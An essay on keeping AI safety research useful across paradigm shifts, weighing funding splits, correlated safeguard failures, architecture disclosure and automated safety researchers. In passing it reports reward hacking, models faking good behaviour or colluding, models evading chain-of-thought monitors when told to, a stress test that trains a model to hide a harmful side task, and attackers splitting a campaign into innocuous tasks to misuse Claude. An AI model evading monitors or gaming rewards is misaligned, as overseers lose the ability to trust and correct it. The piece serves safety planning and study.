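Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, doubts that this will be enough. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview with Shapira, he predicted that language models would plateau before becoming truly dangerous. He expects the real threat to come from systems that learn the way the brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain as two interacting parts. A learning subsystem starts out knowing little and learns from experience, while a steering subsystem built by evolution guides what it learns.

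The nearest equivalent in AI is actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic learns to predict future reward. After each action, the system learns from the difference between what happened and what the critic expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's earlier forecast, r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the forecast from the new situation, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the earlier forecast was 5, the reward is 1, the new forecast is 6 and γ is 0.9. Then δ is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat its action. The forecasts are learned, so the designer influences what the system pursues mainly through r.

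In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that old alignment failures will "come roaring back" with brain-like AGI because programmers write its reward function in code. A designer can ask a language model in plain English to be considerate, but for a brain-like system would have to define consideration as a calculation. He also expects such systems to keep learning on their own without limit, and thinks using AI to help supervise them is unlikely to work. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* describes using them safely as an open technical problem.

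If Byrnes is right, researchers could still run black-box tests, but the results might soon be out of date because the system would keep learning. They would also have to refit probes constantly for the same reason. Most importantly, years of evidence about how language models respond to instructions would be little help in understanding a system that did not get its goals from instructions.

Language models have not plateaued so far, and in 2026 they left little room for improvement on leading benchmarks. They also differ less from Byrnes's brain-like systems than they appear to, because reinforcement learning has already brought reward hacking back in language models. The designs of reward hacking experiments, at least, are therefore among the most likely to be useful for brain-like systems too. Continual learning is a stronger reason to doubt that safety methods will carry over, since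 most current tests rely on a model staying the same after its developers have examined it.

*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* raises two further doubts that would apply even if the architecture never changed. The first is that safety training is optional, so a developer can skip it or undo what another has done. The second is that a system of many well-behaved models may still behave badly, so a method that works on one model may fail on the whole system. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, for example, the attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and gave them to Claude without the context. The essay suggests that this tactic is limited because somebody has to coordinate the tasks. If the coordinator is an AI model, it may need to see enough of the plan to recognise its purpose, and its own alignment would then matter again.

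## How to keep safety research portable, and at what cost

Making safety research more portable usually makes it less useful for today's systems. How much usefulness to give up depends on how likely a paradigm change is, how soon it might come, and what further work on current systems would achieve.

### How much portability is worth buying

Suppose specialised work, such as improving chain-of-thought monitors, is worth 10 if the paradigm lasts and 2 if it changes. Portable work, such as black-box evaluation, is worth 6 either way. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If p is the probability of a change, the expected value of specialised work is

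10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p.

This equals 6 when p is 50%. A funder who can back only one kind of work should choose the specialised kind unless a change is more likely than not.

Most funders can back both, and the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first. Suppose the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of its share of the effort, so that four times the effort produces twice the value. If x is the share that goes to portable work, the total expected value is

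(10 − 8p)√(1 − x) + 6√x.

At the best split, moving a little effort from one kind to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

6/√x = (10 − 8p)/√(1 − x),

and squaring both sides and rearranging gives

x = 36 / [36 + (10 − 8p)²].

If p is 20%, 10 − 8p is 8.4, and its square is about 70.6. The best share for portable work is then 36/106.6, or about a third.

| Chance of a change | Best share for portable work |
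|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

Most of that third (26% of the total effort) would be justified even if the paradigm were certain to last, because specialised work would have used up its best opportunities. The 20% risk of a change adds only eight percentage points. Moving those eight points to portable work lowers the total value by only 0.04 if the paradigm lasts and raises it by 0.31 if the paradigm changes.

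The square root is also a guess. If value grew with the 0.8th power of effort instead, extra people would remain more useful, and the best share at a 20% risk would be about 16%. If returns did not diminish at all, the best share would be zero. People who agree about the chance of a new paradigm can therefore disagree about funding if they disagree about how crowded current research is.

More than theory can count toward the one-third target for portable work. About a sixth of technical safety staff work on evaluations, and many of their tests are portable because they need only a system's outputs. The field may already be closer to the target than the tiny number of people in agent foundations suggests.

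### The case for specialising when time is short

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen opposing the US military. A week later, Christiano put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

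If he is right about the timing, safety researchers should worry less about what their work will be worth in ten years. Suppose the chance of a paradigm change is 10% a year. The chance of at least one change is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, over three years and 65% over ten. In the example above, the best share for portable work would be 37% for someone planning three years ahead and 61% for someone planning ten. Slow research also loses value, however portable it is, because a theory that takes six years to develop cannot help with a crisis that comes in three.

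But the reasons for expecting a crisis soon, such as an explosion of automated research, are often also reasons for expecting the paradigm to change soon. If AI systems did five years' worth of research in each calendar year, they would do fifteen years' worth in three, and the chance of a paradigm change in that time would be 79%.

Christiano's views partly support work on current systems. Patel (2026) wrote in a summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano also thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution during a period of very fast progress.

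He also wants developers to stop improving their pretraining and reinforcement-learning algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks might take six to 12 months. His argument is about security, but the pause would also keep the methods that safety researchers study from changing for a while. He admitted on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Constantin's source, that few people share this view.

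When time is short, the most attractive portable research is the kind that produces useful results quickly. Repeating an existing experiment on another kind of model takes much less time than developing a general theory of agents.

### Saying what a method assumes

The easiest measure is for researchers to state, when they publish a safety method, what it requires from a system, such as access to activations or reasoning in readable text. Anyone planning a new architecture could then see which methods would not work with it.

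The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring listed its assumptions, but its warning about new architectures did not lead to a replacement for the method. A list of assumptions takes perhaps a day to write, but somebody else has to do the work of acting on it. Authors who are required to include one may also copy a standard paragraph from their last paper.

#### Methods that fail together

Assumptions matter most when many methods share them. Developers often rely on several imperfect safeguards, hoping that at least one will work, a strategy called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no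 protection.

Partial overlap can be nearly as harmful. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but half of that risk comes from one cause that makes them all fail together, such as a new architecture. Two safeguards then both fail about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Adding eight more only lowers the chance that they all fail to about 5%, because none of them helps against the shared cause.

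Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers won't pay for the technique in money or performance
- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude
- training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it
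- good behaviour in training generalises dangerously to new situations

| Technique | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 | 0 |
| Feedback from an AI instead of people | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering (finding and changing concepts in a model's activations) | 2 | 0 |
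| Iterated amplification (people split tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results) | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals) | 1 | 2 |

The next two techniques in the table fail under all five conditions that cause RLHF to fail. Combining the three is easy and takes few resources, but adding the second and third to RLHF would give little extra protection. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to their shared reliance on the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. RLHF was also one of the methods that moved most easily from games to language models, so a portable method can still fail at the same time as the methods used alongside it. A funder needs to consider both whether a method is portable and whether it fails independently of the others.

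Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, dangerous generalisation, which makes them a promising combination. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model that had been trained with debate, so the combination remains untested.

Their ratings are judgements based on earlier research, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some of the ratings are debatable. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but they concede in the discussion that systems trained this way may be prone to both. Counting weaknesses also treats them as equally likely. The finding about the three cheap techniques is more reliable because it depends on how obviously similar those techniques are, not on the exact counts.

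Dung and Mai ask authors to say which of a method's weaknesses other methods share. They also want researchers to keep some methods in reserve. For instance, if models trained in the usual way began to resist being switched off, developers would benefit from already having a training method designed to prevent it. A reserve method needs occasional testing on new models so that developers know whether it still works.

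### Repeating results on a second architecture

A list of assumptions is only a prediction about what will break. Researchers can test it by repeating the experiment on a different architecture. The results were reassuring for probes on Mamba, but on Huginn they showed that a tool was misleading.

A second test mainly requires time and a suitable model. Suppose a method is worth 10 now and would be worth 2 after a paradigm change, but improvements prompted by a second test would raise that later value to 4. If the chance of a change is 20%, the test is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, or 4% of the method's present value. That would not justify repeating every experiment, but it could easily justify repeating the few that companies rely on to decide whether a model is safe to release.

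The choice of second architecture also matters, because a result that holds on Mamba is weak evidence about a model that runs its layers in loops. The best candidates are probably looped transformers and models that mix attention with other layers, since designs that suit existing chips can spread fastest. The available models of these kinds are often small and weak, so a method might fail on one because of the model's limited ability rather than its architecture. Testing the method on a standard transformer of similar ability would help show which is responsible.

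### Early disclosure of architecture

Outside researchers can't prepare for an architecture they don't know about. The public learned of Astra's reported loops only two days before its release. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published the following week, would give researchers more warning.

Under Redwood Research's proposal, companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their leading models, a measure of how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. The reports would include internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its development. Outside evaluators would check the figures, but they might not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false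 statements might be enough.

Companies would also share evidence, perhaps every six months, about how easily people can monitor their models. In one proposed stress test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without getting caught. The testers first ask it to avoid the monitor, then improve the instructions, and then train it to evade detection. If even the trained model can't do the task unnoticed, monitoring has passed a much harder test than reading the reasoning of a model that has no incentive to hide anything. Each company would also publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability, and disclose roughly how much of its research effort goes into risky designs.

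Such tests can produce unwelcome results. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to. It found no sign that the models hid reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggested that they could evade the monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But OpenAI published the finding at the model's launch, when changing the architecture would have been expensive.

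Redwood Research acknowledges that disclosure would mean sharing some intellectual property. A single depth figure reveals little about how to build a model, but details of an unusual design could help competitors, and a company that disclosed alone would be the only one at a disadvantage. The benefit is also uncertain because a company could report a large increase in depth and release the model anyway. The proposal mainly targets chain-of-thought monitoring, so someone adapting an interpretability tool would need to know more about the layers. A small public model with the same layout would help them most, but the proposal doesn't ask for one.

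### Protected venues and partial lotteries

Researchers are more likely to do portable work if they can publish it. Lotfi and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that benchmarks drive out ideas with no immediate use. They suggest that conferences rank papers separately on criteria such as benchmark results and new ideas, then accept the best papers from each ranking. Reviewers now often average the scores, which favours papers that do fairly well on everything. Lotfi and colleagues also want reviewers to treat strong disagreement about a paper as a sign that it may be challenging the field's assumptions.

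They would combine this with some random selection. For example, a conference with room for 100 papers could accept 70 by score and draw the other 30 at random from 150 that had passed a quality check, giving each of those a 20% chance. Randomness can improve the selection because hurried reviewers tend to rely on the same shortcut, such as checking whether a paper beats a benchmark, and adding more reviewers doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

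The historical cases in the paper are weaker support than they look. In 2014 a reviewer doubted that the first paper on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train by competing, was strong enough for a leading conference. Ordinary review still worked, because the conference accepted the paper, which became one of the most cited in machine learning. LSTM, the design behind many later speech systems, was published in 1997 but attracted few citations for years, and a new venue would not necessarily have brought it more readers.

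A protected venue costs little to run, but it will also publish some work that should have been rejected. It helps researchers' careers only if employers value the papers it publishes. A theorist with three papers at a small alignment conference may still lose a job to someone with one paper at ICML. Based on the hiring model, the venue could help more if the same community also controlled some jobs.

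### Long grants

Lotfi and colleagues also call for long-horizon funding but say little about how long it should last or who should receive it. The best-known evidence comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. Those grants had specific aims, lasted three to five years and ended at once if the agency did not renew them.

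According to MIT News, the study tracked the work of 73 scientists who received HHMI support between 1993 and 1995, following them until 2006. It compared them with two other groups, 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 with an NIH award for highly promising projects. The researchers gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's work changed over time. They counted papers among the most cited 5% and 1%, and treated new keywords as a sign that a scientist had moved to new subjects.

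The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in more novel directions. This is encouraging because most scientists who change direction lose impact. Perhaps patient funding gives people time to get through the first weak papers in a new area.

But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its judges may have noticed promise that earlier publications did not show. The programme also combined long support with freedom and tolerance of failure, so we can't tell from the study how much a longer grant would achieve by itself. The blogger behind Nintil called the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and noted that Azoulay himself was unsure whether the model would work beyond a small elite.

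AI safety funders would be supporting younger people with shorter records, in a field where success is harder to recognise. A five-year grant also ties up money for too long, given Christiano's warning. Funding a person instead of a fixed project, as HHMI did, can reduce that risk. If a new architecture appears in the second year, the researcher can change plans without applying for another grant, much as Mark Raizen used his unrestricted money to stop working on optical lattices.

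### Reserve funding for minority approaches

Funders could also set aside a fixed share of their money for approaches that most of the field doubts. A 2007 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman shows how this might help. Scientists in the model choose between an established method with a known success rate and a slightly better new one whose rate they have to learn. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, shares the results with certain colleagues and updates their beliefs. If an unlucky run of results persuades everyone to abandon the new method, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

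In a simplified example, the old method works half the time and the new one 60% of the time, though nobody knows yet that the new one is better. Three groups each try the new method ten times. If they pool their results and abandon it when fewer than 15 of the 30 trials succeed, there is about a 10% chance that they all give up. If each group instead judges by its own ten trials and gives up when fewer than five succeed, each has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 0.5%. Individual mistakes become more likely, however, with a 42% chance that at least one group abandons the better method.

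Lotfi and colleagues cite Zollman for the trade-off that closely connected communities agree sooner but loosely connected ones are more likely to end up with the right answer. In a 2010 paper, Zollman added that stubbornness can also help a community reach the right answer, because scientists with strong initial beliefs keep testing a method after others have given up. This diversity is useful only if it is temporary, because combining stubborn scientists with poor communication can keep a community divided long after the evidence should have settled the question.

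Later work made the result look less general. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, little data in each round and only a small difference between the methods. On easier problems, sharing more information does no harm and speeds up agreement. All of these results come from simulations, and real scientists also choose projects for money, status and curiosity.

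The criticism helps show where a reserve fund would be useful. Researchers are unlikely to abandon a good jailbreak defence because of unlucky results, since they can test it so often. Theories about controlling superintelligence are studied under conditions much closer to those in which Zollman's effect appears.

A reserve for approaches that most of the field doubts could be small. Five per cent of the roughly 600 full-time technical staff counted in 2025 would be 30 people, nearly four times the number working on agent foundations, and CIFAR kept neural network research going with modest sums. The fund would need some reviewers who work on these approaches, outsiders to ask what result would count as failure, and a date for deciding whether to continue. Otherwise, a fund meant to keep several approaches going temporarily could support the same unsuccessful group for decades. Most of the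 money would probably yield only evidence that an approach does not work.

Some approaches are too expensive for a small reserve. Dung and Mai argue that companies have little reason to build something like Scientist AI if it would perform worse than ordinary models, so governments may have to pay for it. A public programme would face less commercial pressure, but it would cost far more than a few research posts and would have to decide early which design to build.

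### Whether automated researchers solve the career problem

An AI agent has no promotion to miss and no reputation in an old subject to protect. If agents did most safety research, the career risks that discourage people from changing direction might stop mattering.

In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten problems, such as deception or flattery, in small language models. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on benchmarks and shared the results. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers also contributed ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

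The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the people could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. Each agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so a full run by five agents cost $960, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

#### Old methods, faster

The agents kept choosing the same methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-flattering answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% were to train it to prefer some answers to others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, although their setup probably contributed. It gave each method about 30 minutes on one chip, which left little room for reinforcement learning.

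Unlike a researcher with a career at stake, the agents readily changed course when the scores justified it. On two problems, most of them switched to a different training method about halfway through. But they need a score to improve against, and Chen and colleagues warn that they have none when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. These are the failures that a new paradigm is most likely to bring.

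People can push the agents towards less familiar ideas. When a second model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In open-ended tests, the new method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing flattery. Asking for novelty is therefore easy, but someone still has to find out which new ideas are good.

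Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a related skill, deciding which experiments to run. Models and human experts chose experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran them all. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

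Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Neither these nor the human submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, so on short tasks with clear scores the models were no more conservative than the experts. But the test gave everyone a fixed problem, and lock-in affects which problems people choose. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

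*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problem. It compared groups of AI agents with communities of human researchers and found that the agents reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas people pursued, and 26% at matching the papers people cited. Reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the agents' proposals 20 points below real 2026 papers on expected success, but only 4 points below on presentation. The proposals with no human counterpart were further behind in execution than the others. Agents can evidently propose ideas that people are not pursuing, but they are not yet good at finding better ones.

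#### One model in many laboratories

A thousand research agents may all be copies of one model, without the variety that human researchers get from having different teachers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that such agents will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers because these dominate their training data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern among scientists who use AI.

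If the same model also reviewed papers and grant applications, its preferences would affect both which ideas are proposed and how they are judged. In the hiring model, bias is most dangerous when nearly all the evaluators come from one camp. Using models from several developers would help, but only to the extent that their preferences differed despite being learned from much the same literature.

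Agents are better suited to keeping existing safety work up to date. Repeating a known experiment on a new architecture is tedious and rarely advances a researcher's career, but it has a clear procedure and a checkable result. In an early test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating safety training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. If agents can do the same for a model with a new architecture, developers could rebuild some of their safety training in days. The researchers this frees could work on failures that have no benchmark yet, if employers will hire them for that work.
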